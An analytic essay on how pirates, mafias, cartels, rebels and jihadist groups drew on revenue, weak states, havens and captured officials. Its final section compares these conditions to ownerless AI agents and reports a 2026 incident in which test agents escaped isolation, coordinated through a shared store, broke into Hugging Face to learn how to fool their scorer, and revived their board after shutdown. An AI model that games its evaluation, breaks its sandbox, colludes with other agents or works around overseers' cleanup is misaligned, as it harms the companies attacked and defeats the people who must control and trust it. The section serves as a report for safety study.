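Coltan is bulky. A miner may dig up 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms. A gold miner typically finds no more than ten grams a day, which he can easily hide.

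When the coltan boom began in 2000, the share of coltan municipalities that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points for gold municipalities. Many armed groups then settled at the mines as "stationary bandits", the economist Mancur Olson's term for robbers who stay in one place and regularly tax the people there. They blocked the road out, taxed each load and protected the miners. They settled mainly near airstrips, where traders could fly the coltan out.

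When the price of gold rose, groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived. They could not find the gold, so they taxed people instead, through work permits, poll taxes and charges for selling at the market. They set up tax administrations and courts to collect these taxes. Sánchez de la Sierra combined signs of armed control and protection into an index. Doubling the price of coltan raised the index by 0.16 standard deviations at mines, and doubling the price of gold raised it by 0.33 in villages.

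A good that is easy to hide from a government is also easy to hide from a militia. Armed groups could collect money from coltan at a roadblock, but gold was easier to hide, which gave them a reason to govern. During the coltan boom, some groups dismantled the administrations they had been running in nearby villages. Army units were more common during the gold boom and militias during the coltan boom, but the effect of gold on taxes and administration remains after accounting for this difference.

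One militia, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in September 2017. It taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages, or about 16 taxpayers for each member. It held a census, charged a monthly poll tax, and controlled the sale of beer, liquor and cigarettes.

A group that expects to tax a village next year has some reason not to ruin it this year. Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues tested this in *On the Ends of the State* by studying a military operation that stopped Congolese armed groups from taxing certain villages. The groups then began to plunder those villages. Cutting off a group's income may weaken it in the long run, but civilians can suffer first if soldiers do not stay to protect them.

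### Does easy money weaken discipline?

The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argued in *Inside Rebellion* (2007) that early wealth harms a rebel movement. A movement with no money can offer recruits only promises, so it attracts people who believe in its cause. A movement that is rich from the start attracts people who want to be paid soon, and its leaders struggle to stop them from robbing civilians.

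Colombia offers a partial test of Weinstein's argument, because the FARC and the paramilitaries both relied on cocaine money. According to Dube and Vargas, the paramilitaries reportedly paid regular wages above the official minimum, while some former FARC fighters said they had received food, clothing and occasional payments but no salary. The paramilitaries' national force disbanded within a decade, while the FARC held together for half a century. This supports Weinstein if the money a group has when it forms matters more than what it earns later. The FARC was poor for its first 18 years and had time to build a disciplined organization before much cocaine money arrived.

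The evidence from Congo is harder to explain by money alone. Village militias and outside armed groups both taxed minerals, but households considered the militias legitimate in 75% of the periods when militias controlled a village, compared with 17% for the outside groups. The outside groups carried out 60% of the 931 attacks on villages that Sánchez de la Sierra recorded, and most of those attacks included pillage. Almost all militia members belonged to the same ethnic group as the village chief, while fewer than a fifth of the outsiders did. Weinstein also thought that social ties restrain rebels, and here they seem to have mattered more than the source of income.

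The Islamic State is also evidence against the claim that easy money weakens discipline. Even in its worst years it had plenty of money coming in from Mosul, yet it still recorded its spending carefully and kept pursuing the same aims. Easy money probably damages discipline most when recruits have no other reason to join.

### When states share the income

Lootable wealth can also fund a government. Snyder argues that rulers cannot run an industry of scattered diggers or illegal farmers themselves, but they can bargain for a share of the income, which he calls "joint extraction". Rulers can threaten to destroy the crop or close the trade routes, and they can offer protection from rivals, amnesty or help in making illegal profits legal. If the bargain fails, rulers lose the revenue and rebels may get it.

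Siaka Stevens ruled Sierra Leone from 1968 to 1985 and peacefully handed power to a successor he had chosen. The country had the same diamonds when civil war broke out in 1991. In Burma, the drug trade expanded greatly in the 1990s as the military regime made peace with many of the rebels who had relied on it for money. The PRI's old arrangement with Mexico's traffickers also fits Snyder's argument.

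Snyder also cites Botswana, a stable democracy and leading diamond exporter, but the example is weak because most of Botswana's diamonds come from large industrial mines that a government can easily guard and tax.

Colombia's government had less freedom to make such a bargain. Snyder thinks US pressure kept the state from sharing drug income and so forced it into a violent confrontation with the cartels. That is plausible for the years after 1984, when the government rejected the traffickers' offer to retire. In the 1970s, though, the central bank bought traffickers' dollars without asking where they came from, which was a mild form of sharing.

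These bargains tend to last only as long as the rulers who made them. Sierra Leone's ended in civil war, Mexico's broke down when the PRI began losing elections, and Burma returned to widespread war after a coup in 2021. Bargaining can also damage the state's legitimacy. Henn and colleagues found that it did in Congo, although villages escaped the plunder where the state negotiated with rebels instead of attacking them.

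### Revenue before and after escalation

| Group | Income before it became a serious threat | Income afterwards | Large revenue first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic pirates | Silver from the Florida wrecks | Plunder sold at Nassau | No |
| Sicilian Mafia | Protection, including of lemon groves | Construction in Palermo, then heroin | Partly |
| Medellín cartel | Cocaine, about $2 billion a year by the traffickers' own estimate | Cocaine | Yes |
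| FARC | Very little until 1982 | Coca taxes and ransoms, probably a few hundred million dollars a year | No |
| Mexican cartels | Cocaine and other drugs, under official protection | Drugs, extortion and stolen fuel | Yes |
| PCC | Members' dues and small-scale drug sales | Cocaine exports; at least $876 million a year in total since 2020 | No |
| Islamic State | Almost $1 million a month from Mosul in 2008–09 | Oil, bank deposits and taxes on millions of people | Partly |

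Only the Medellín and Mexican traffickers were clearly rich before they became a threat to the state. The Mafia and the Islamic State had enough steady income to survive, but they earned far more once they had political allies or territory. The FARC and the PCC built organizations that could control people, then used those organizations to enter the cocaine business. For most of these groups, large revenue was at least as much a result of power as a cause of it.

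Early wealth also did not determine what a group would do. The Cali traffickers sold cocaine in the same years as Escobar, but they spent their money on politicians instead of bombs.

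## Weak states and ungoverned territory

A group with money still has to evade police and soldiers, and some governments are much worse than others at finding rebels. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) bases its explanation of civil war on this difference. Like Janet Lewis's work on Uganda, it argues that new rebels survive only if they stay hidden and their neighbors don't inform on them. Most of all, the rebels need a state that polices the countryside badly. Grievances often motivate rebels, but they are too common to explain why war breaks out in one country and not another.

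Fearon and Laitin identified 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, each with at least 1,000 deaths. They left out 13 wars against colonial rule and estimated how a country's characteristics changed its chance of a new war. The table gives that chance over ten years for an otherwise typical country. Incomes are in 1985 dollars.

| Characteristic | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
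| Income per person | 1% at $9,505 | 18% at $573 |
| Mountains | 6.5% with none | 13.2% if they cover about half the country |
| Population | 6.4% with 1.4 million people | 16.4% with 56.3 million |
| Oil | 10% for a typical country | 21% if fuel is over a third of export revenue |

The odds of civil war were also about five times higher in a state's first two years of independence. After allowing for income, Fearon and Laitin found no clear link between civil war and their measures of grievance, which included ethnic diversity, lack of democracy, income inequality, and discrimination against minority languages and religions.

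### Income as a measure of state capacity

Fearon and Laitin treat income mainly as a sign of how good a country's police, army and local administration are. But poor countries also have fewer roads, and their young men give up less by joining a rebellion. Fearon and Laitin acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these explanations. They favor state capacity partly because income predicted war better than the share of young men in the population or their schooling did.

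Better measures of state capacity are available. *Measuring state capacity* (Hendrix, 2010) compared 15 measures and recommended two: the state's ability to collect taxes and surveys of the quality of its bureaucracy. *Fragilité des États, indicateurs de gouvernance et risque de guerre civile* (Fearon, 2011) later found that countries with worse governance ratings than their income would predict had a significantly higher risk of civil war over the next five to ten years. This supports the argument that low state capacity makes civil war more likely, although the experts may rate a country poorly because they already expect conflict there.

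The evidence is also weaker for changes within a country than for differences between countries. The typical country's income roughly doubled between 1950 and 1999, which by Fearon and Laitin's estimates should have cut its odds of war by about 35%, yet wars kept breaking out at much the same rate. When they compared each country only with itself over time, income had a statistically significant effect in one version of the test but not in another. *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War* found that the worldwide effect disappears after allowing for fixed differences between countries and for events that affect all countries in the same year, though it remains strong in sub-Saharan Africa.

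Even a real effect may not help much with forecasting. An 18% risk over ten years is about 2% a year, so most warnings of war in a given year would be false alarms, even for the poorest countries. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, complain that such research has produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about where war will start.

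### Grievance and exclusion from power

The finding on grievance has not held up as well. Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, object that a country's ethnic diversity doesn't show who holds power. They recorded which ethnic groups had a share of state power in each country from 1946 to 2005. Groups shut out of power were more likely to fight the government, especially if they had lost power recently, like Iraq's Sunni Arabs after 2003.

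Exclusion can also result from war. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) traced the events leading to 15 major civil wars since the end of the Cold War. In nine, an excluded group mobilized over its grievances before the war began. In the other six, earlier fighting had produced the exclusion. The paper covered only cases that ended in war, so it does not measure how often excluded groups stay peaceful.

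The same study offers a way to reconcile the two theories. In the nine cases where grievance came first, governments either repressed people indiscriminately or switched between concessions and refusal. They tended to do this when they lacked the capacity to identify the actual rebels or follow any policy consistently. A weak state can therefore create grievances as well as fail to contain them, as Maliki's government did with its mass arrests of Sunni men in 2013.

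### Havens across borders

Even a capable state's police and soldiers have to stop at its border. *Transnational Rebels* (Salehyan, 2011) argues that rebels organize in neighboring countries for this reason. Salehyan found that a majority of rebel organizations since 1945 operated from such sanctuaries, according to The North Texan, his university's magazine. The host may be too weak to expel the rebels, or it may be a rival government willing to help them.

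Attacking a haven abroad can turn a civil war into an international dispute. In 2008, Colombia killed the FARC leader Raúl Reyes at a camp just inside Ecuador. Ecuador broke off diplomatic relations, and Venezuela ordered troops to its border with Colombia.

But a base abroad can also be a sign of defeat. The Ugandan rebels had one because the government had driven them across a border. The Islamic State gained much more from Syria because it had kept its networks in Iraq and could use fighters from one country in the other.

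### Why collapsed states can be bad havens

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials worried that terrorists would settle in places no government controlled, such as Somalia, which had had no working central government since 1991. Ken Menkhaus, a political scientist who studies the country, argued that Somalia was a difficult place for foreign terrorists. Outsiders were conspicuous there and had to pay local clans for protection, and any of their hosts might rob or betray them. The United States would also be less hesitant to send in commandos, because there was no government whose sovereignty it had to consider. Neighboring Kenya offered terrorists banks, flights and Western targets, as well as police who took bribes.

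Stewart Patrick, a foreign policy expert, reached a similar conclusion about weak states around the world. Criminals who move goods or money need ports, phones and banks, which collapsed states rarely have. He also stressed that some governments could act against criminal and terrorist groups but choose not to. Al-Qaeda's main haven before 2001 was Afghanistan, where the Taliban controlled most of the country and protected the group.

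Most places without a national government still have clans, militias or elders who decide who may stay, and an armed group has to come to terms with them or defeat them. "Ungoverned" is therefore often a misleading word for a haven, though it was accurate for Nassau in 1715.

### Somali piracy

Somali piracy surged between 2005 and 2011, according to C4ADS (2013), a research organization that contributed to a World Bank study of the problem. C4ADS calls piracy a symptom of the breakdown of Somalia's political system, and it's true that no national government could stop the pirates. But Somalia was already lawless in the early 1990s, so lawlessness alone doesn't explain why the surge came more than a decade later.

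Somali pirates needed political stability, the economist Anja Shortland explains in The Global Observatory's *In Somalia, Political Stability Benefits Pirates* (2013). They captured ships for ransom, and to get the highest price they had to keep the ship safe and the crew in reasonable condition, sometimes for up to three years, while the ship was anchored in plain sight of the coast. During a local war, they could lose the ship to a militia or be unable to supply their guards.

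Shortland and Percy concluded in *The Business of Piracy in Somalia* that greater stability helped the pirates' business, so restoring some order on land would not necessarily end piracy. It might become even harder to remove if it became part of the structures of a new state.

The pirates also needed permission from whoever controlled the shore. *Protector's Choice* (Shortland and Varese, 2014) used a dataset of piracy incidents to explain why only some parts of the coast had pirates. Communities that profited from ports and trade routes refused to protect pirates, who would have frightened away merchant ships. Clans with no share in that trade had less to lose by accepting the pirates' money. This suggests that building a road or harbor might reduce piracy more than building a police station, though poor communities without trade may differ from port towns in other ways.

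The International Maritime Bureau, which tracks piracy for the shipping industry, counted 237 attacks by Somali pirates in 2011, 75 in 2012 and 15 in 2013. Merchant ships had begun to carry armed guards, sail faster through dangerous waters and fit secure rooms where the crew could hide. Warships from many countries patrolled the area, and several states put captured pirates on trial. Patrols alone probably did not cause the decline, because they were already in place while attacks were rising.

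This steep fall counts against Shortland and Percy's forecast that piracy would be "difficult, if not impossible," to control. They were right that patrols had not changed the incentives on land, but shipowners put guards on board, who made attacks fail at sea even where the coast was friendly to pirates.

The protection depended on continued spending by others, and it weakened as many shipowners cut back on guards and attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement kept navies busy in the Red Sea. In December 2023 pirates seized the cargo ship *Ruen* and held it for three months, until Indian commandos recaptured it. In November 2025 pirates boarded the tanker *Hellas Aphrodite*, but the crew locked themselves in a secure room and a European warship reached them the next day. Through 2025, attacks remained far rarer than in 2011. In a study of the revival, Uttam Roy concludes that the earlier decline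 did not last and that deterrence at sea is only part of the explanation.

### When the state arrives and the gang stays

Gangs in a modern city benefit even more from a functioning state. In a 2020 survey of Latin America, 14% of respondents said criminals kept order, improved security or reduced crime where they lived, with national figures ranging from 5% to 26%. The survey produced the estimate that 77 to 101 million Latin Americans live with criminal governance. Reweighting to correct for an unrepresentative sample lowers this to between 67 and 90 million, but the estimate could also be too low, because people may have been afraid to tell an interviewer about the local gang. Even the lower range is too large for criminal governance to be confined to remote places that officials never visit.

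Medellín's city government tested whether it could displace gangs by doing more of the work that gangs do. It chose 80 neighborhoods where the state was weak and armed groups competed with it. In half of them, it increased the street presence of civilian staff tenfold for two years, offering social services and helping to settle disputes.

Blattman, Duncan and colleagues found no decrease in gang rule. Lessing, Blattman and colleagues report in *State-building on the Margin* that residents' opinion of the government did improve where the state had already been stronger. Where the state had been weakest, the program failed, mainly because the city struggled to deliver what it had promised. If that pattern holds generally, a small effort in the worst-governed places may achieve nothing.

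The experiment lasted only two years and involved no extra police, so it provides little evidence about what policing can do. The researchers also compared blocks in Medellín over a longer period. New administrative borders had given some blocks better access to government services than similar blocks nearby, and the difference lasted for 30 years. Gangs governed more in the blocks where the state was more present.

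In *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the gangs' drug income. Gang leaders told the researchers that gangs govern to protect drug sales from the police. Residents who can rely on the gang to deal with a thief have less reason to call an officer, who might notice the drugs.

Suppose a gang earns 100 a month from drugs and would lose 10 of that to police raids if it ignored the residents. Keeping order would halve those losses but cost 8, so the gang would save only 5 and has no reason to do it. If the police become more active and the expected losses rise to 30, keeping order saves 15 and is worth the cost. Here, a stronger state gives the gang a reason to govern. This depends on the drug money, so it may not apply to a gang that lives by extorting the same residents.

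Residents may value services for their own sake, but a government that hopes to use them to remove a gang also has to reduce what the gang earns.

### JNIM and the roads to Bamako

Mali shows what can happen when a state holds its towns but not the roads between them. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an alliance of jihadist groups linked to al-Qaeda, formed in 2017 and spread from northern and central Mali into Burkina Faso and Niger. By 2025 it had about 6,000 fighters, according to a common estimate. Mali's army took power in coups in 2020 and 2021. French troops, who had driven jihadists out of the northern cities in 2013, left in 2022, and UN peacekeepers left in 2023. The government hired Russian fighters instead. UN investigators found that Malian soldiers and their foreign partners killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura in 2022, most of them by execution.

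French support may once have helped protect governments like Mali's from civil war. Fearon and Laitin counted only three civil wars before 1990 in France's 16 former colonies in sub-Saharan Africa, about a quarter of the rate elsewhere in the region. They attribute the difference to France's readiness to defend friendly rulers, though with so few wars it could be chance. A state that depends on a foreign patron for its capacity can lose it quickly when the patron leaves.

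Mali has no coast and imports its fuel by road. In September 2025 JNIM announced a blockade and began burning tankers on the routes from Senegal and Ivory Coast. By late October drivers in Bamako, the capital, were queuing for days, and the government closed schools across the country for two weeks. Army escorts later got more fuel through.

A blockade can work without stopping most trucks. If each trip carries a 5% risk of attack, a driver who makes 20 trips has a 64% chance of being attacked at least once, and many drivers will refuse to go. Vigil Consilium's *Does corridor pressure tighten or ease?* (2026) therefore compares the tankers JNIM destroys with those that arrive under escort, a more informative measure than the group's announcements.

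On 25 April 2026 JNIM and a separatist group, the Azawad Liberation Front, attacked Bamako and several other towns and killed the defense minister, Sadio Camara. Five days later JNIM imposed a new blockade on the capital's western roads, trapping hundreds of people, according to allAfrica's *JNIM's Blockade Tactics Threaten West Africa's Trade Corridors* (2026). The people the authorities arrested after the attacks included serving soldiers.

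In June, JNIM lifted a nearly two-year blockade of the road from Bamako to Mourdiah and Nara, as allAfrica's *Le blocus jihadiste levé sur la route menant à Mourdiah et Nara* (2026) reported. But in September it attacked a post on the edge of Bamako and used explosive drones against a drone base at Sévaré, according to allAfrica's *Les jihadistes remettent la pression aux Fama et leurs alliés* (2026).

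In late November the jihadist group JNIM gave the people of Tonka, a town near Timbuktu, an ultimatum and then began to blockade the town. allAfrica's *Les jihadistes du Jnim amorcent le blocus de Tonka, près de Tombouctou* (2026) reported that the Sunday market could not open and that gunmen had fired on the army detachment there. By 1 December nobody could enter or leave, according to Le Quotidien's *Les jihadistes font le blocus d'une ville au nord du Mali* (2026).

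JNIM is well past the nuisance stage, even though it has not taken Bamako. Daniele Garofalo (2026), in *JNIM*, thinks the group's recruitment depends less on mass belief in its ideology than on offering protection and turning local grievances into obedience. Maymi (2026), in *Governing Under JNIM in Mali*, warns against simple explanations of a conflict that also involves other rebels and self-defense militias. Still, the blockades exploit the army's inability to guard hundreds of miles of road every day, even when it can station soldiers in the towns.

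### The weakness behind each of the seven groups

| Group | What the state could not or would not do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic pirates | Govern or garrison Nassau | Run a navy and tax its home country |
| Sicilian Mafia | Protect property and witnesses; convict men with political friends | Send troops anywhere in Sicily |
| Medellín cartel | Keep judges and police alive and honest | Hold elections, run banks and airports |
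| FARC | Police remote valleys and jungles | Govern the large cities |
| Mexican cartels | Keep local police and prosecutors independent of traffickers | Deploy the army nationwide |
| PCC | Protect and control inmates inside its prisons | Arrest and imprison huge numbers of people |
| Islamic State | Command a reliable army in Sunni areas; control the Syrian border | Collect oil revenue and hold Baghdad |

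Fearon and Laitin's theory fits the FARC best, since the group survived in rough country that the state barely reached. It also fits the Islamic State's early recovery, except that the group hid in a large city, where Fearon and Laitin would expect informers to be a greater danger. The group reduced that danger by murdering Sunni opponents.

National income would have been a poor predictor of where the other groups grew. Italy was one of the world's richest countries when the Mafia bombed it in 1992 and 1993, and São Paulo has the largest economy of any Brazilian state. Their governments were capable overall, but the institutions the groups needed to escape or control were weak.

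## Bribery and the capture of institutions

Police forces and courts in Italy, Colombia and Mexico could have done much more against criminal groups, but the groups often prevented this by bribing or intimidating the people who worked there.

### From a policeman to the town council

A trafficker can bribe a policeman to ignore a shipment, or intimidate him by threatening his family. The bribe buys a single decision, and a different officer may be on duty for the next shipment, so a trafficker with regular business will prefer to pay the local commander every month to cover all the officers under him.

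But politicians can replace a commander, which gives a larger group a reason to help politicians with campaign money or votes. This is called co-optation, and it gives the politician a lasting interest in the group's success, because he will need its help at the next election. Co-optation becomes state capture when the group itself controls government decisions, for example by putting its own member in charge of public contracts. Groups can skip steps, as Escobar did when he ran for Congress himself.

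Italian investigators have found several of these methods in use at the same time. Since 1991 the national government has been able to dissolve town councils with links to organized crime, and by April 2021 it had done so 327 times. *Organized Crime, Captured Politicians, and the Allocation of Public Resources* (Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco) uses the official reports to classify these links. In about 27% of cases, elected officials belonged to the criminal group. In Nardodipace, a town in Calabria, a local mafioso's son served as deputy mayor and then as a councillor.

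More often the group influenced the council from outside. The mayor of Gricignano di Aversa, near Naples, promised a clan future financial benefits in return for election support. In Seminara, in Calabria, a clan bought votes. Control through threats was less common.

### Silver or lead

Colombian traffickers offered officials a choice of *plata o plomo*, silver or lead, meaning a bribe or a bullet. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, built a model of this choice. An official who takes a bribe of $b$ bears a cost of $c$, which covers his conscience and the risk that someone will catch him. If he refuses, the group inflicts harm of $p$. He accepts when

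$$b \geq c - p$$

Suppose an official who takes a bribe faces an expected penalty of 100. Without a threat, the group has to pay him at least 100. If it can threaten him with harm of 80 for refusing, any bribe above 20 is enough. A small bribe may therefore be a sign that an official is frightened rather than unusually greedy.

The threat also makes the job less attractive. An official who accepts a bribe of 20 and bears a penalty of 100 is 80 worse off, and so is one who refuses. A job that pays 300 is then worth only 220, and a lawyer who earns 250 in private practice will not apply. Without threats, the bribe would be 100, which would cancel out the penalty and leave the job worth 300. Threats therefore lower the quality of the people who seek office, and the model predicts that violent places will have both more corruption and less able politicians.

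The model measures ability by what a person could earn elsewhere and leaves out people who take a dangerous job from a sense of duty. The evidence on its prediction is mixed. *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics* (Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti, 2018) cites studies in which Italian politicians from areas under criminal control had poorer earning prospects outside politics. But the paper's own data on members of parliament show that violence before elections had no effect on the winners' education and only small effects on their age and experience.

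A group pays only the officials who accept its bribes and has to punish only those who refuse, so where nearly everyone gives in, it rarely has to carry out a threat. In June 2002 the FARC demanded the resignation of 463 of Colombia's 1,098 mayors. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. By one count, about 1,600 of the country's 4,500 judges had also received death threats. When court employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests and armored cars instead of higher pay.

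The problem can reinforce itself, because poor officials enforce the law badly, which makes threats easier to carry out and drives away more good candidates. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that even a temporary crackdown might break this cycle permanently, though they show only that this is possible in theory.

They also find an argument for giving officials immunity from prosecution. Immunity protects honest officials where courts are so weak that a group can threaten them with false charges, but it mostly protects the corrupt where courts work well. Italy's members of parliament had immunity until 1993. Between 1983 and 1993, prosecutors sought to investigate eleven of them as active members of criminal organizations, and all eleven belonged to the Christian Democrats or allied parties.

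### Protection that keeps the peace

Corrupt officials can also restrain the criminals they protect. *Drugs, Violence, and State-Sponsored Protection Rackets in Mexico and Colombia*, by Snyder and Durán Martínez, describes state-sponsored protection rackets, in which officials take a share of a trafficker's profits and in return ignore his business or enforce the law only against his rivals. An illegal market can be peaceful while such an arrangement lasts. Violence can follow when the arrangement breaks down, even if the cause was a reform meant to reduce corruption.

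A trafficker has less reason to keep the peace when he expects his protection to end soon. In a simple example, he makes 70 a month after paying his protector, and would make nothing without him. He could gain 500 by attacking a rival, but the protector would then drop him. If he expects the protector to stay in office for two more years, the attack would cost him 1,680 in lost income, so he keeps the peace. If he expects a new police chief to replace the protector in six months, it would cost him only 420, so he attacks. Traffickers who expect their rivals to reason this way also have a motive to strike first.

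Dismissing many corrupt officials at once can have the same effect. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, quotes the drug policy researcher Peter Reuter, who argues that mass dismissals cause violence as traffickers search for new protectors. This fits what happened in Mexico when opposition parties began winning governorships.

But protection brings peace only if officials can make every important group accept the arrangement. García Luna's help for the Sinaloa Cartel gave its rivals no reason to stop fighting.

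### Murders before Italian elections

The Sicilian Mafia was allied with governing politicians and also killed their opponents. Alesina and colleagues listed 452 people whom the Mafia killed between 1945 and 2013, excluding members of criminal organizations. On average, it killed a politician, party worker or trade unionist less than once a year. In the twelve months before a national election, the rate was 1.9 to 2.8 times as high as at other times, depending on the statistical controls. Murders of police, judges and entrepreneurs did not clearly change. The size of the increase is uncertain because there were only about 50 political murders in the 69 years.

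Homicide records going back to 1887 show a similar pattern. Before national elections, the homicide rate in Sicily, Calabria and Campania rose by about 1.5 per 100,000 people relative to other regions. The records show no such rise under Fascism, when there was no real election to influence, but the estimate for those years is too imprecise to rule out a rise of the usual size.

Changes in the electoral system provide better evidence that the violence was political. Under proportional representation after the war, homicides rose most when the national contest was close. After Italy moved most seats to single-member districts in 1993, homicides rose most in provinces with many close district races.

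The murders seem to have reduced the vote for the Left, which the Mafia opposed. An additional political murder in a Sicilian municipality was associated with a fall of about 2.4 percentage points in the Left's vote share. On 1 May 1947, days after the Left had won Sicily's regional election, gunmen fired on a peasant celebration at Portella della Ginestra and killed eleven people. The Communists' and Socialists' combined share of the Sicilian vote fell from 30.4% in that election to 20.9% in the national election a year later. The start of the Cold War may explain much of this loss, but the Left lost more ground near the massacre than farther away.

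Violence also affected what politicians said after they won office. Alesina and colleagues counted references to the Mafia in 8,833 speeches by members of parliament from Sicily. Mafia murders in general made these members mention the Mafia more, but murders of political figures made them mention it less, especially members from the Left. This finding comes from comparing only 14 parliaments, but speeches in the two weeks after a murder show much the same pattern.

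Local politicians seem to face more violence after elections than before them. One proposed explanation is that a criminal group already knows where the national parties stand, but has to wait to see how a new mayor from a purely local party will behave. It can then offer the mayor a bribe and threaten to kill him if he refuses.

### What captured councils spend

Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco studied what criminal groups do with a council they have captured, using 124 towns in Sicily, Calabria and Campania whose councils the government dissolved. They counted each council as captured from its election until its dissolution, and compared its accounts with those of other towns and with the same town's earlier accounts.

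Captured councils devoted about 39% of their investment budgets to construction and waste management, compared with a norm of 34%, though they did not spend more in total. These businesses are easy to enter, provide local jobs and let a group launder money. The councils also collected about a fifth less of the waste tax they expected, perhaps because residents saw little reason to pay for a poor service. The tax result is less certain because it weakens when the comparison allows for different trends in each province.

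Captured councils were no more likely than others to run a deficit. Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco think this may be deliberate, to avoid attention. The study covers only groups that the authorities caught. More skillful groups may still control towns in the comparison group, in which case the true effects are larger than these estimates.

Criminal organizations also target money from the national government. The economics site VoxEU reports an estimate that the Mafia diverted about 35% of public transfers in Sicily. The estimate depends on why firms in areas with more Mafia crime received more subsidies. Mafia-connected firms may have taken the money, but the state may also have been trying to create jobs there.

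### Paramilitary votes in Colombia

Armed groups can also make themselves useful to a national government. Colombia's paramilitaries entered electoral politics in 2001 and may have heavily influenced the election of up to a third of the legislature in 2002 and 2006. Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, in *The Monopoly of Violence*, argue that this influence gave the government a reason not to eliminate them.

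Suppose the paramilitaries can force 80% of a district to vote for the president. If he would have won 70% there anyway, they add 10 points to his share of the vote. If he would have won only 30%, they add 50 points, and he could lose the next election if he removed them. The theory therefore predicts that paramilitaries will last longest where they deliver votes the president could not win by himself. Data from 1991 to 2006 broadly fit this prediction.

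The researchers also listed the 20 senators who drew the largest share of their votes from areas with many paramilitary attacks. By May 2009 the authorities had arrested seven of them over paramilitary links and were investigating three more. Courts had convicted two of the seven and acquitted two others. Senators with more votes from such areas were more likely to support lenient terms for paramilitaries who disarmed, including protection from extradition, and to let President Uribe run for a second term.

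None of this proves that Uribe made a deal with the paramilitaries. His conservative policies were closer to what they wanted, so they had reason to help him without being asked, and he later extradited 14 of their leaders to the United States. Voters in these areas may also have become more conservative on their own. But there is separate evidence of coercion and vote rigging, and a change in public opinion would not explain the arrests.

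Acemoglu and colleagues did not find that the FARC had a similar influence on elections. The FARC could drive mayors from office with threats, but the paramilitaries were better at getting their preferred candidates elected.

The study also suggests that rising national income does not necessarily strengthen the state. Colombia grew richer, more urban and better educated for a century without disarming its private armies.

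### When capture replaces fighting

Capture is attractive to a group when officials can deliver what it wants and will stay in office long enough to do so. Escobar and the Mafia both turned to large-scale violence against the state after political influence failed them. Escobar did so after he lost his seat in Congress, and the Mafia after the maxi-trial verdict became final.

A group that loses an ally can also look for another. When the Christian Democrats collapsed, Mafia families needed new political partners. *Organized crime and electoral outcomes* (2016) links the Mafia's presence in Sicilian towns to more votes for Silvio Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, between 1994 and 2013. This correlation cannot show that the party agreed to anything with the Mafia.

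Open violence can also increase support for the state. In *Organized Crime, Violence and Support for the State*, Campedelli, Daniele and colleagues showed 6,000 Italians news images of organized crime violence, and the participants' trust in institutions rose. Earlier research found that victims of crime trust the state less, so the effect may be limited to people who see the violence from a distance. When a group bombs the capital, many people will see the attack only in the news.

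Capture seldom replaces violence completely, because the threat of violence keeps bribes low and officials obedient. But attacks can become rare as more officials accept bribes. If a gang attacks every official who refuses its bribes, a town where 30 of 100 officials refuse will have 30 attacks, and a town where only two of 100 refuse will have two. The second town looks much safer, although the gang controls nearly all of its officials.

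Other signs of danger can be missing too. A captured government has no reason to pass emergency laws or send in the army, and its elections and budgets may look normal. In Italy, the investigations that led to councils being dissolved usually began with information from police or magistrates, which an official from outside the town then followed up. Poor accounts very rarely prompted them. Fewer people have the power to investigate a national ministry from outside, and it took a court in another country to convict García Luna.

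## Whether the same conditions exist for ownerless AI agents

Money, safe havens, recruits, weak enforcement, corruptible officials and late recognition all helped the seven groups grow. Each has some counterpart for ownerless AI agents, although nobody has confirmed that such an agent exists. In June 2026, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues knew of no confirmed case (*Signals in the Noise*, 2026). In October, Sourbut still classed a full escape as hypothetical, though he noted that AI agents had already broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems (*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, 2026). The best evidence therefore comes from agents that had an owner.

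### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of how well its models could exploit security flaws. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used.

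Two researchers from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in an attack from 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data.

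The agents also developed a hierarchy, which the Atlantic pirates never had above the level of a single crew. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that started the board passed its work to a newer one with more computing power. The successor gave out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided further. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with the successor.

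METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it and pass the test. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, but the investigators did not describe any plan to survive beyond the test or to gain power for its own sake.

The message board of 8 July revived an earlier one. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the same software store since May, and in late June they took administrator control of it. Their heavy use crashed the store on 4 July. The next day OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and over two days it blocked the weaknesses it had found. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents had a new board running a day later. The model mainly responsible had been in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI later found that training had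 rewarded this kind of improvised communication, and the cleanup had not removed the learned behavior.

A second revival followed on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI stopped the test soon after, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the model that drove the attack.

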